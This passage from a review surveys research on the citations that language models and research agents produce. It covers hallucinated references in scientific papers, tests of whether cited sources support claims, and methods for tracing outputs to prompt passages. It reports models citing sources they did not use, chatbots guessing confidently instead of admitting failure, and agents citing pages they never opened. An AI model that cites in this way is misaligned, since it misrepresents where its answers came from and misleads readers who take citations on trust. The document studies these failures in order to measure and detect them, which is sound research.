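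Agreement between models may be more useful in practice. The databases contained 16.5 percent of the titles that only one model produced, 87.4 percent of those from two models, and 95.6 percent of those from three or more. Repeating a prompt to the same model also helped. The databases contained 88.9 percent of the titles that came up in at least two of three attempts, compared with 28.6 percent of those that came up once. This is probably because a model generates a different fake title each time but repeats the same real one. Copying from a shared list of candidates would also produce agreement on real papers, so the gain may be smaller when models rely on memory alone.

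A researcher who keeps only the references that several models suggest will lose many obscure but relevant ones, because models tend to agree on famous papers. The median confirmed paper had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, while a typical paper in these fields has 50 to 100. Agreement also doesn't show whether the paper supports the claim.

### Invented references in the scientific literature

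Authors delete or correct some of the references a model suggests, so tests of models alone don't show how many invented references end up in papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Their software extracted the titles and found 95.1 percent of them in two large databases. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic references, such as news stories, and corrected titles the software had misread, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54 percent. The team then searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

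Some genuine references still fail to match, because a database lacks the work or the software garbles the title. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable in all four collections through late 2022, before most researchers had access to a capable chatbot. Zhao and colleagues use that share as a baseline for ordinary errors and attribute only the later excess to language models.

Suppose that 1 percent of references failed to match before 2023 and that 1.4 percent fail now. Among 100,000 new references, 1,400 would be unmatched. The method would attribute 1,000 of these to ordinary error and 400 to hallucination, but it wouldn't show which 400 were hallucinated. An unmatched reference picked at random would more likely be an ordinary error than an invention. The estimate applies to a whole population of papers, and it would be unfair to use it to judge a particular reference or author.

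By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts papers in law and the social sciences. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 hallucinated references were added to the four collections in 2025, assuming the trends continued to December.

The estimate relies on the ordinary error rate not having changed. If authors had started to cite more works that the databases don't cover, some of those works would have been counted as hallucinations. But the excess was larger in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, and in individual papers with more of those signs, as one would expect if language models were the main cause. The estimate may also be too low. The team accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with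 the same title, so an invented work that several papers had already cited could have been accepted as real.

Few papers consist mostly of invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Many authors seem to accept a batch of suggestions from a model, most of them real, and miss the one or two that aren't. A reader who spot-checks a few references in such a paper will probably find nothing wrong.

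### Do the sources support the text?

Checking whether a cited work supports a claim means reading it, which is much harder than searching for its title. Medicine has some of the most detailed evidence from such checks. SourceCheckup, an evaluation developed at Stanford, breaks a model's answer to a medical question into statements and checks each against the sources cited. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, has described an early round in which the researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions and examined more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources.

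Four of the models invented a significant share of the web addresses they cited. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering, did not, but up to 30 percent of its statements were unsupported by any source it gave, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Only about 10 percent of the answers from Gemini Pro, then a new model, were fully supported.

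Results for whole answers look worse than results for individual statements because a single unsupported statement means the whole answer isn't fully supported. If each statement independently had a 5 percent chance of lacking support, only about 60 percent of ten-statement answers would be fully supported. The whole-answer figure is probably more relevant to a patient who acts on the entire answer.

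In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of whether chatbots could identify the sources of news excerpts. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. It chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among the first three results.

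The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37 percent and Grok 3 on 94 percent. Of Grok 3's 200 links, 154 led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but used hedging language in only 15 responses, and it answered every query.

The Tow Center acknowledges that most people don't use chatbots this way. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, and the team ran each query only once. The test is best read as evidence that the tools guessed when they should have admitted failure. It doesn't measure how often a claim in an ordinary news answer lacks support.

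The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a study closer to normal use, in which journalists assessed answers to questions about the news. EBU (2025) reports that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue and that 31 percent had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy errors, such as invented details or outdated information, affected 20 percent. At least a tenth of the answers therefore had serious sourcing problems but no major accuracy errors.

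As with the 2023 search engines, one product strongly affected the average. According to the full EBU and BBC report, 72 percent of Gemini's responses had a significant sourcing issue, while every other assistant was below 25 percent. There were also signs of improvement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the BBC found significant issues in 51 percent of answers to questions about its own news in February 2025, compared with 37 percent in the later study.

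These news results are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The EBU still relied on its October 2025 figures when it called for regulation at a United Nations event in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

There is even less evidence on research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. *DeepER-Med*, which presents such a system for medicine, says that the real-world performance of existing agents has not been examined enough and that most evaluations use simplified questions. An agent's report may cite dozens of sources, so even a low error rate per citation could leave several bad citations in each report. The SourceCheckup results are also a reason for caution, because they show that searching the web can eliminate invented links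 without ensuring that the linked pages support the text.

### How automatic judges err

At this scale, researchers often use a language model to decide whether a source supports a claim. In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on sentences from computer science papers, using the reference each sentence's human author had chosen as the right answer. GPT-4o never accepted a wrong citation, but it accepted only 16 to 17 percent of the correct ones when it had just the abstract of the cited paper, and 36 to 38 percent when it had the full text.

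A judge like this makes systems look much worse than they are. Suppose 79 percent of a system's citations are correct. A judge that accepts 38 percent of correct citations and no incorrect ones would give the system a score of 30 percent. If developers used the same judge to filter training data, they would throw away most of the good examples.

Choi and colleagues attribute the false rejections to a lack of specialist knowledge. GPT-4o was sensitive to small differences in terminology, so it might reject a paper that described the same idea in other words. Scholarly citations are unusually hard to judge because authors often assume that readers know the field. Comparing a news summary with an article should be easier, so the 38 percent figure should not be applied there. But the result suggests checking an automatic judge against human experts in the field where it will be used.

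The researchers' remedy, CiteGuard, lets the judge look for more evidence by searching inside papers and reading the text around a claim. Given a sentence with its reference removed, CiteGuard running on the model DeepSeek-R1 found the original reference 68.1 percent of the time, compared with 69.2 percent for humans.

The human score is low partly because a claim often has more than one good source. When CiteGuard ran on another model, Kimi-K2, and could suggest up to five papers, its suggestions included the original reference for 71 percent of the sentences. Annotators found at least one suitable paper for 88 percent. An evaluation that accepts only the original reference will therefore mark some good citations as wrong.

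### Citations and trust

Citation errors would do less damage if readers checked the citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on both trust and checking. Each of the 303 participants asked ten questions of their own choice and received answers of up to three sentences from ChatGPT, with no citations, one or five, depending on the group. Some participants saw links that a web search had returned for the answer, and others saw random links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

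Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations brought no more trust than one. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant links, but still more than answers with no citations.

Every group got answers from the same chatbot, so the citations raised trust without making the text more accurate. Even the relevant links were post-rationalizations, because the software searched for them only after ChatGPT had written its answer.

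Few participants checked the citations. To see where a link led, a participant had to move the mouse over its number, and the researchers counted this as checking. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 percent. Fewer than half of the participants who saw citations checked even one. The share who read a cited page must have been smaller, since opening a page and finding the relevant passage takes far more effort than moving the mouse over a number.

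Participants gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them, so people check when they already have doubts. Checking may also have caused the doubts, particularly for participants who found a random link. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it assigned citations at random but let participants choose whether to check them.

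Surveys of everyday use have similar results, though they rely on self-reports. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), an article in the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes survey evidence that trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. If so, a chatbot may gain credibility by attributing a false claim to a respected broadcaster, and the broadcaster may be blamed for the error.

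It can be reasonable not to check a citation. Someone who asks out of curiosity what year a bridge opened loses little if the answer is wrong. But citations seem to reassure people whether or not anyone has verified them, and they look the same in a medical answer as in a trivial one.

### Do editors and moderators catch the errors?

People who vet work professionally have more reason to check citations than casual readers do, and an invented reference should be among the easiest errors for them to find. Zhao and colleagues examined two points at which someone might have caught one.

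The first was moderation at arXiv, where staff and automated tools screen submissions before they appear. The researchers had access to 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, about 2.2 percent of their references were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators were therefore more likely to reject manuscripts with more hallucinated references, even though arXiv doesn't ask them to audit reference lists. But far more manuscripts were accepted than rejected, and the team estimates that 78.8 percent of hallucinated references passed moderation.

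Zhao and colleagues also examined whether journals removed hallucinated references. They traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions that journals published after editing and peer review, and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references were still there. This figure may somewhat overstate what editors missed, because some unmatched references are real works that the databases lack, which journals have no reason to remove. Journals in the top tenth by scientific impact had clearly lower rates of hallucinated references and those in the bottom tenth had higher rates, but between these extremes a journal's standing made no consistent difference.

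Checking may also become harder as the errors accumulate. When a published paper cites a work that doesn't exist, Google Scholar can create an entry for it from that citation alone. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries in all four collections. A careful reader who searches for the title will then find an entry with authors, a year and perhaps a few citing papers, and may reasonably conclude that the work is real.

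## Did the model use the source it cites?

A cited page can support a statement without having played any part in producing it. To rule this out, Wallat and colleagues define citation faithfulness with three conditions. A citation is faithful if:

1. the cited document is one that the system retrieved and put in the prompt,
2. the document supports the claim, and
3. the document had a causal effect on the claim.

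The system's logs can show whether the model received the cited page, and a reader or an entailment model can check whether the page supports the answer. The text doesn't show whether the model used the page, because an answer copied from the page can be identical to one the model produced from its training data.

To find out whether a model used the source it cites, researchers have to change the prompt and see how the output changes. Wallat and colleagues propose two tests. In the first, researchers alter the relevant fact in the cited document, and the model should change its answer or base it on something else. In the second, they add an irrelevant document, and the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does.

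### Planting a phrase in another document

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG. They used 1,444 questions that real users had asked and that Wikipedia can answer. The test had four steps:

1. Command-R+ received five Wikipedia passages with each question and wrote an answer with citations. For example, it answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and cited two passages.
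2. The researchers copied a cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, to the end of another document. Here they added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. They asked the question again with the altered document in the prompt.
4. They kept the answers that repeated the phrase, which were 63 to 70 percent of the total, and counted how often the model now cited the altered document for it.

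In the *Rocky* example, the model cited the two original passages and the Nixon passage as well.

The results depended heavily on which document received the phrase. When it was a random passage retrieved for another question, Command-R+ cited it in 12 percent of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57 percent (273 of 476) for passages the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55 percent (290 of 525) for passages it had cited for a different statement.

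According to the paper's abstract, up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. That rate comes from one of three conditions, for one model, Command-R+, after the researchers had altered a document to attract a citation. It also leaves out the answers that didn't repeat the phrase. If those count as failures to cite the altered document, the rate falls to 39 percent (273 of 702). Neither rate estimates how often Command-R+ post-rationalizes when its documents are unaltered.

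### Is this post-rationalization?

The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage. Post-rationalization is the more specific claim that the model answers from parametric memory and then finds a document that seems to agree. But Command-R+ could have taken Carl Weathers' name from the two genuine sources, which were still in the prompt, and then cited every passage that contained it. The Nixon citation would still be unfaithful, even though the answer came from the documents. The test is therefore good evidence that the model cites by matching words, but weaker evidence about where its answers come from.

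Some of the altered documents may also have supported the claim. A passage about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" could reasonably be read as naming a member of the cast, unlike a Nixon speech that ends with an actor's name, and the high rates came from relevant passages of this kind. To check, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered document. It produced the phrase again in 14 to 21 percent of cases, compared with roughly 30 to 40 percent when given documents it had originally cited. They conclude that most of the altered documents did not contain the claim. This is plausible, but the check is noisy, because the model failed to reproduce the phrase more than half the time even with the original sources.

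*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on four sets of questions. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary.

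They also added a control that the original study lacked, measuring how often the model cites the same document without the planted words. For relevant but uncited passages, the count is zero by design, because they chose passages that the model had not cited for that claim. For random passages, it was 17 of 7,625 cases across all the models they tested, so the planted words caused nearly all of the citations.

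The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Qwen cited the altered passage for the planted statement in 11 to 20 percent of cases, using Wallat and colleagues' method of counting only citations attached to that statement. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer raises the rate to 79 to 90 percent. That higher rate is misleading as a sign of widespread post-rationalization, because the rate was 100 percent even without the planted words, since the researchers had selected passages that were already cited.

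| Document that received the phrase | Command-R+ (Wallat and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B (Khan and Bhuyan) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12% | 2–11% |
| Relevant but uncited | 57% | 3–15% |
| Cited for another statement | 55% | 11–20% |

Part of the gap between the two models may come from the format. Command-R+ cited three documents per statement on average, so it could add the altered one to its list. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so their model could cite the altered passage only in place of the real source. They also counted every answer, including those that didn't repeat the phrase. They report roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions, but they too measured this rate after planting the altered passage.

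Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that in the flagged cases the model could be following its instructions. The prompt tells it to answer from the passages, and after the edit the cited passage does contain the words. Checking a sample by hand would show how often this explanation fits, but they have not done so.

They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. Two of the agents followed the planted words about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on one dataset. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points or more. It makes sense that this training changed little, because an agent that attaches the wrong citation to a correct answer still earns the full reward.

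### Changing the fact itself

The other test, changing the fact in the document, comes closer to showing where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a year, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model still gives the original number, it must have used its memory, because the number is no longer in the prompt.

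Asked when the Seljuk Empire began, Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct year, 1037, but cited two passages that had been edited to give 1866. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote 1967, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

Across six models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the answers that the researchers could classify came from the model's memory. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had the lowest rate, and Llama-3.1-8B had the highest. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages, so a reader could hardly tell the two apart by whether they had a citation.

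These rates depend on how the passages are edited. An earlier version of the experiment changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading like "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this cut the measured rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. The same model also fell back on its memory more often when the false year was further from the true one, in 4.6 percent of cases when it was two to five years off and 16.3 percent when it was more than a century off. Rejecting an impossible date is good judgment, so Abbas and colleagues describe what they measure as resistance to contradicting evidence.

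Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any documents for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. So the model can use a document even when it could answer from memory. It is harder to tell whether it does so when the document is unaltered and agrees with its memory. If both point to 1932, either would have been enough to produce the answer, which makes it difficult to apply the condition that the document "had a causal effect".

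Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with entailment software, but it did no better than chance (AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 for their main checker). They argue that any check of support must fail here, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. That is a good argument about ordinary documents, but it doesn't explain this result, because the software missed contradictions between the answers and the edited passages. After the edit, none of the passages contained the number that the model remembered, so a reader who looked for it in the cited passages would have caught all 35 of Qwen2.5-7B's answers from memory.

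### Inside one model's decision to cite

These experiments examine only the model's inputs and outputs. van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to look inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document in the prompt, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated fact of the same form. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", the model tended to open a bracket for a citation when the document was relevant and to end the sentence with a full stop when it wasn't.

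To find out which parts of the network make this choice, the researchers copied an activation from one run into the other, let the model finish its computation and measured how far its preference moved. They measured the preference as the logit of the bracket minus the logit of the full stop, where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The patching score is:

score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

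The clean run has the relevant document, and the corrupted run has the unrelated one. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a gap of 6. If copying one activation into the corrupted run raises the difference from −2 to 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5, meaning that half of the preference for citing was restored. A score of 0 means that copying the activation had no effect, and a score of 1 means that it restored the preference completely.

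One important signal was at the word "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, swapping the activation at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The early layers seem to mark the name as one that also occurs in the document. Many attention heads in the middle layers then affect whether the model cites the document. Disrupting a single head could remove more than 60 percent of the preference for citing, while restoring one typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent. This suggests that several conditions have to hold before the model cites.

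The activation at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive, although we would expect it to be if the model had cited the document because it found the answer there. Van Dort and Heuss infer from this that the citation may come from a separate process that runs alongside the answer and relies on shallow cues such as matching names. A model that worked this way might well cite the engineering page for the opening date of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, because the page names the bridge.

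However, the experiment doesn't establish that it would. The unrelated documents were about other entities, so the model could tell the two kinds apart just by matching names. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They studied only one fairly small model.

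The identified components do affect citing. Multiplying the output of the components that favor citation by 1.2 recovered more than 90 percent of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Multiplying the output of another set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. But amplifying the components across the whole dataset made the model cite relevant documents more often and irrelevant ones slightly more often. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, so amplifying them could just as easily add a citation to an answer the model produced from memory.

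The method helped much less on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents. Amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent. At a slightly stronger setting, the number of correct answers with exactly the right citations rose from 4 to 124 out of 6,808, or 1.8 percent. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because phrases like "from Document 1" didn't count as citations.

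### Evidence from 2026 systems

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or agents built on them, so their rates can't be assumed to hold for current frontier models. The trend with size is also hard to extrapolate. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, the rate of answers from memory rose from 1.2 percent in the smallest Qwen model to 13.3 percent in the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. But in about a quarter of cases, the largest model gave both the altered value and the one from memory, and flagged the source as apparently wrong, which the smaller models almost never did.

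*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on newer systems. GPT 5.6 Luna opened at most 19 percent of the pages it cited in its research reports, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 2.3 percent. The agents cited the rest straight from search results, which often include extracts, so an agent may have taken a claim from a page it never opened. The finding limits how much of each source the agents can have read, but it doesn't show that they wrote from memory. Showing that would require a planting or substitution test, and anyone who can edit a model's documents and read its answers can run either one.

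### Does use matter if the source supports the claim?

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports a statement, and contributive attribution identifies a source that caused the model to produce it. Readers arguably need only the first. A historian who remembers that a bridge opened in 1932 and then looks up the archive page to cite it has done nothing wrong. The AIS standard doesn't require the model to have used the source either. Saxena and colleagues also found that adding citations after writing can cover more sources while keeping correctness competitive.

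This argument seems right for a reader who opens the page and finds the date, because the page is equally good evidence whether or not the model used it. But Ding and colleagues found that few readers check citations. The rest have to take the citation as a sign that the answer is as reliable as its source.

Suppose the archive is right about 99 percent of dates and the model's memory is right about 80 percent. If the model copies each date accurately from the archive, 99 percent of its cited dates will be right, even if nobody checks them. If it writes dates from memory and cites whichever archive page covers the topic, only 80 percent will be right, and the archive's good reputation will make the wrong ones more convincing. A reliable check that removed every date the archive doesn't support would solve most of this problem, even if the model kept writing from memory. Using the archive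 therefore matters to these readers mainly because it makes unchecked dates more likely to be supported, and it matters less as automatic checking improves.

Checking that a cited document supports the answer is not enough when the documents disagree. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year, 1923, and its prompt contains both the archive page, which gives 1932, and the guidebook, which gives 1923. If the model looks for a document that matches the year it learned, it will cite the guidebook. That citation passes the check, and the reader never learns that a better source in the same prompt disagrees. A model that weighed the documents before answering might have chosen the archive page.

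Whether a model used the source it cites also matters to people who have to explain or correct its output. Worledge and colleagues point out that a corroborating source does little to explain why a model wrote something false. By contrast, *ContextCite* (2024), a context attribution method, can identify a passage that the model misread, even though no passage supports what it wrote. In law, a decision is supposed to follow from the authority it names. But in *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) found that models usually named the right authority, while their verdicts changed much less consistently when the authority was swapped.

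Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source, much as the RAEL scheme does. This would be an improvement if the model could identify where its answer came from, but RAEL's labels sometimes seem to be wrong. When memory and documents conflict, the model can still be useful without identifying which one it relied on. It can report that the archive gives 1932 and its memory gives 1923, so the reader has a reason to open the page.

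## How can an output be traced to passages in the prompt?

Planting a phrase or changing a date in the prompt shows how a model responds to one edit. Context attribution extends this to the whole prompt, scoring every passage by how much it influenced a statement in the output. Software can then cite the highest-scoring passages, regardless of which ones the model cited.

### Deleting one passage at a time

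The simplest method is leave-one-out ablation. The software keeps the answer fixed, deletes one passage from the prompt, and runs the shortened prompt and the same answer through the model to see how probable the answer is now. The passage's score is the fall in log-probability:

score = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except this one)

SelfCite's training reward builds on the same kind of deletion. Suppose the prompt contains the archive page, the engineering page and the guidebook with the wrong year, and the model answers that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932. With made-up probabilities, the scores might be:

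| Passage deleted | Probability of "1932" | Log-probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | −0.22 | |
| Archive page | 10% | −2.30 | 2.08 |
| Engineering page | 80% | −0.22 | 0 |
| Guidebook | 95% | −0.05 | −0.17 |

The archive page has a high score because the answer depends on it. The guidebook has a negative score because removing its wrong year makes the model more confident in 1932.

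The method needs one run for the full prompt and one more for each passage, so scoring every sentence of a long article can take hundreds of runs. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces this computation in several ways. It reuses the model's computations for the text before the deleted passage, which avoids about half of the arithmetic. It can also delete whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that affected the answer. Using a smaller model of the same family to score the large model's answer saves the most computation. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Together, these shortcuts can make the calculation more than 300 times faster, so that scoring an answer takes about a thirtieth of the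 time needed to generate it.

Even if the average correlation is high, the small model's scores could be wrong in the cases that matter most for grounding. If the large model has memorized the bridge's opening date and the small model has not, only the small model needs the archive page to answer. Its scores would then attribute the answer to the archive page, even though the large model wrote it from memory.

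### Deleting random sets of passages

*ContextCite*, a method from MIT, deletes many passages at once and works out each one's contribution statistically:

1. The software splits the documents into sources, usually sentences, and keeps or drops each one at random with equal probability.
2. It measures how probable the original answer is when only the remaining sources are in the prompt.
3. It repeats this at least 32 times and fits a linear model that predicts the answer's probability from which sources were present.
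4. Each source's weight in the linear model becomes its attribution score.

Before fitting, the software converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but log-odds can take any value, which suits a linear model better. The fitted model is

log-odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where vᵢ is 1 if source i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the source's weight, and b is the estimate for a prompt with no sources. In the bridge example, the engineering page makes no difference, so four rows cover all eight possible subsets:

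| In the prompt | Probability of "1932" | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive page and guidebook | 80% | −0.22 | 1.39 |
| Archive page only | 95% | −0.05 | 2.94 |
| Guidebook only | 10% | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| Neither | 35% | −1.05 | −0.62 |

Weights of 3.6 for the archive page, −1.6 for the guidebook and 0 for the engineering page, with b at −0.6, fit all four rows closely. Log-probabilities would have fitted less well, because adding the archive page raises them by 2.08 when the guidebook is present but by only 1.00 when it is absent. The value of b corresponds to a probability of about 35 percent that the model would write 1932 from parametric memory alone.

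Real prompts contain many more sources, so ContextCite fits a sparse model with LASSO, a method that sets most of the weights to zero. This works because a typical statement depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences. The number of subsets needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. With 32 subsets, attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, but the runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every statement in the answer.

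Deleting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. *ContextCite* gives the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, so some of the deletion's measured effect comes from this change in meaning.

### When two passages state the same fact

Suppose we replace the guidebook with a museum page that also gives 1932. The probability of "1932" is 95 percent if the prompt contains either page or both, and 35 percent if it contains neither. As with SelfCite's reward, deleting either page has no effect while the other remains, so leave-one-out ablation gives both pages a score of zero. Someone reading the scores might conclude that the model answered from memory.

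Random subsets help because about a quarter of them omit both pages. The best linear fit gives each page a weight of about 1.8, so both get credit. But the fit is poor, since it predicts a probability of 57 percent when neither page is present and the true value is 35 percent. With ten copies of the fact, only one subset in 1,024 would omit them all, so a sample of 32 subsets would usually not include one, and every weight would be close to zero.

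*ContextCite* acknowledges this weakness and suggests setting aside a few random deletions to test the fitted model. That check could expose the poor fit with two copies, but it would be much less useful with ten because nearly every test subset would still contain at least one copy. A simpler check is to delete all the documents at once. If the probability falls from 95 to 35 percent, the documents mattered, even though no single page seemed to matter.

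### How researchers score a trace

Since nobody knows in advance which passages a model used, researchers test whether the scores predict the effect of deleting text. One measure, the top-k drop, removes the k passages with the highest scores and measures how much the answer's log-probability falls. In the original bridge example, with k = 1, the drop is 2.08 for a method that ranks the archive page first and 0 for one that ranks the engineering page first.

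The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests how well the passages' scores predict the answer's probability for new random subsets of passages. Researchers add up the scores of the passages in each subset, then compare the ranking of these sums with the ranking of the answer's actual probabilities. A result of 1 means that the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

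With 32 subsets, *ContextCite* matched or beat four simpler methods across three datasets and two models. One of these methods summed the model's attention to each passage, averaged over all attention heads. It came close to ContextCite with Llama-3-8B but did badly with Phi-3-mini, so a developer can't assume average attention will work on a new model.

Both measures use the effect of deleting passages as the ground truth, which favors methods that learn from deletions. They also don't test whether a passage supports the answer, so a method rightly scores well when it identifies a misleading passage as the cause of an error.

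### Gradients and attention

A developer with access to the model's internal computations can use them to avoid repeated deletions. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, which compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the documents for each token in the answer. A large shift marks a token as context-sensitive. For each of these tokens, MIRAGE finds the token that would have been most likely without the documents. It then computes gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each document token would alter the relative probability of the two. For example, if the model wrote 1932 but would have written 1923 without the documents, the gradients indicate which words in the documents made 1932 more likely. MIRAGE then cites the documents that contain the most influential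 words.

MIRAGE requires no training. It needs two ordinary runs of the model, plus one backward pass to compute gradients for every context-sensitive token. On short answers in five languages, its citations agreed with human annotators in 83 percent of cases. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters reached 84 percent on text machine-translated into English. On longer answers, MIRAGE raised the citation F1 of the model Zephyr from 30.6, when the model wrote its own citations, to 45.6. The gain with Llama 2 was smaller, from 26.0 to 27.6.

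However, the annotators and the entailment model judged whether documents supported the output, so these results don't directly measure whether the documents influenced it. In one of the paper's examples, a document explains that entering a code on the keypad will stop a false alarm, but the model wrote that entering the code can *prevent* false alarms. MIRAGE linked the sentence to no document, while the model's own citation and the entailment model both linked it to the alarm document. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE, since the document doesn't support the sentence. But if the model misread the document, a method that measures influence should have linked the sentence to it. A deletion test could show whether the claim came from the document or from the model's training.

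Attention is cheaper still, because the model computes it while writing. The difficulty is that heads do different jobs. When a model listed the lengths of three field goals in a football game, one head focused on "27", "21" and "25" in the match report, while two others focused on apparently unrelated words. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore learn how far to trust each head. Their method, AT2, computes

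score of a passage = sum over all heads of (learned weight × attention from the answer to the passage)

AT2 learns its weights once per model by making 32 random deletions in each of 2,000 training examples, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as a linear model fitted separately to each answer with many deletions, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. Weights learned from a general dataset worked about as well as weights learned from examples of the task itself.

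*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images, predicting the effect of hiding each image region. The predictor learns only from cases where the model's final answer was correct, so it might be less reliable on hallucinated answers, which are the ones a user most needs to trace.

*Reading Citations from Attention*, an anonymous conference submission, relies on only one attention head. The researchers chose it using answers to 200 questions about long documents. They looked for the head that most often focused on the source sentence closest in meaning to each clause of an answer, and penalized heads that concentrated on one sentence when no source matched. The model then answers new questions with no instruction to cite, and the software adds up the chosen head's attention to each source sentence.

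The software also adds a citation to a clause only when a score is above −0.7. The score is the largest share of attention on any one sentence minus a measure of spread, which runs from 0 when all the attention is on one sentence to 1 when it is even. Suppose one sentence in a 100-sentence document receives 80 percent of the attention and the others share the rest equally. The score is 0.80 − 0.31 = 0.49, so the clause gets a citation. If the attention is spread evenly, the score is 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 and the clause gets none.

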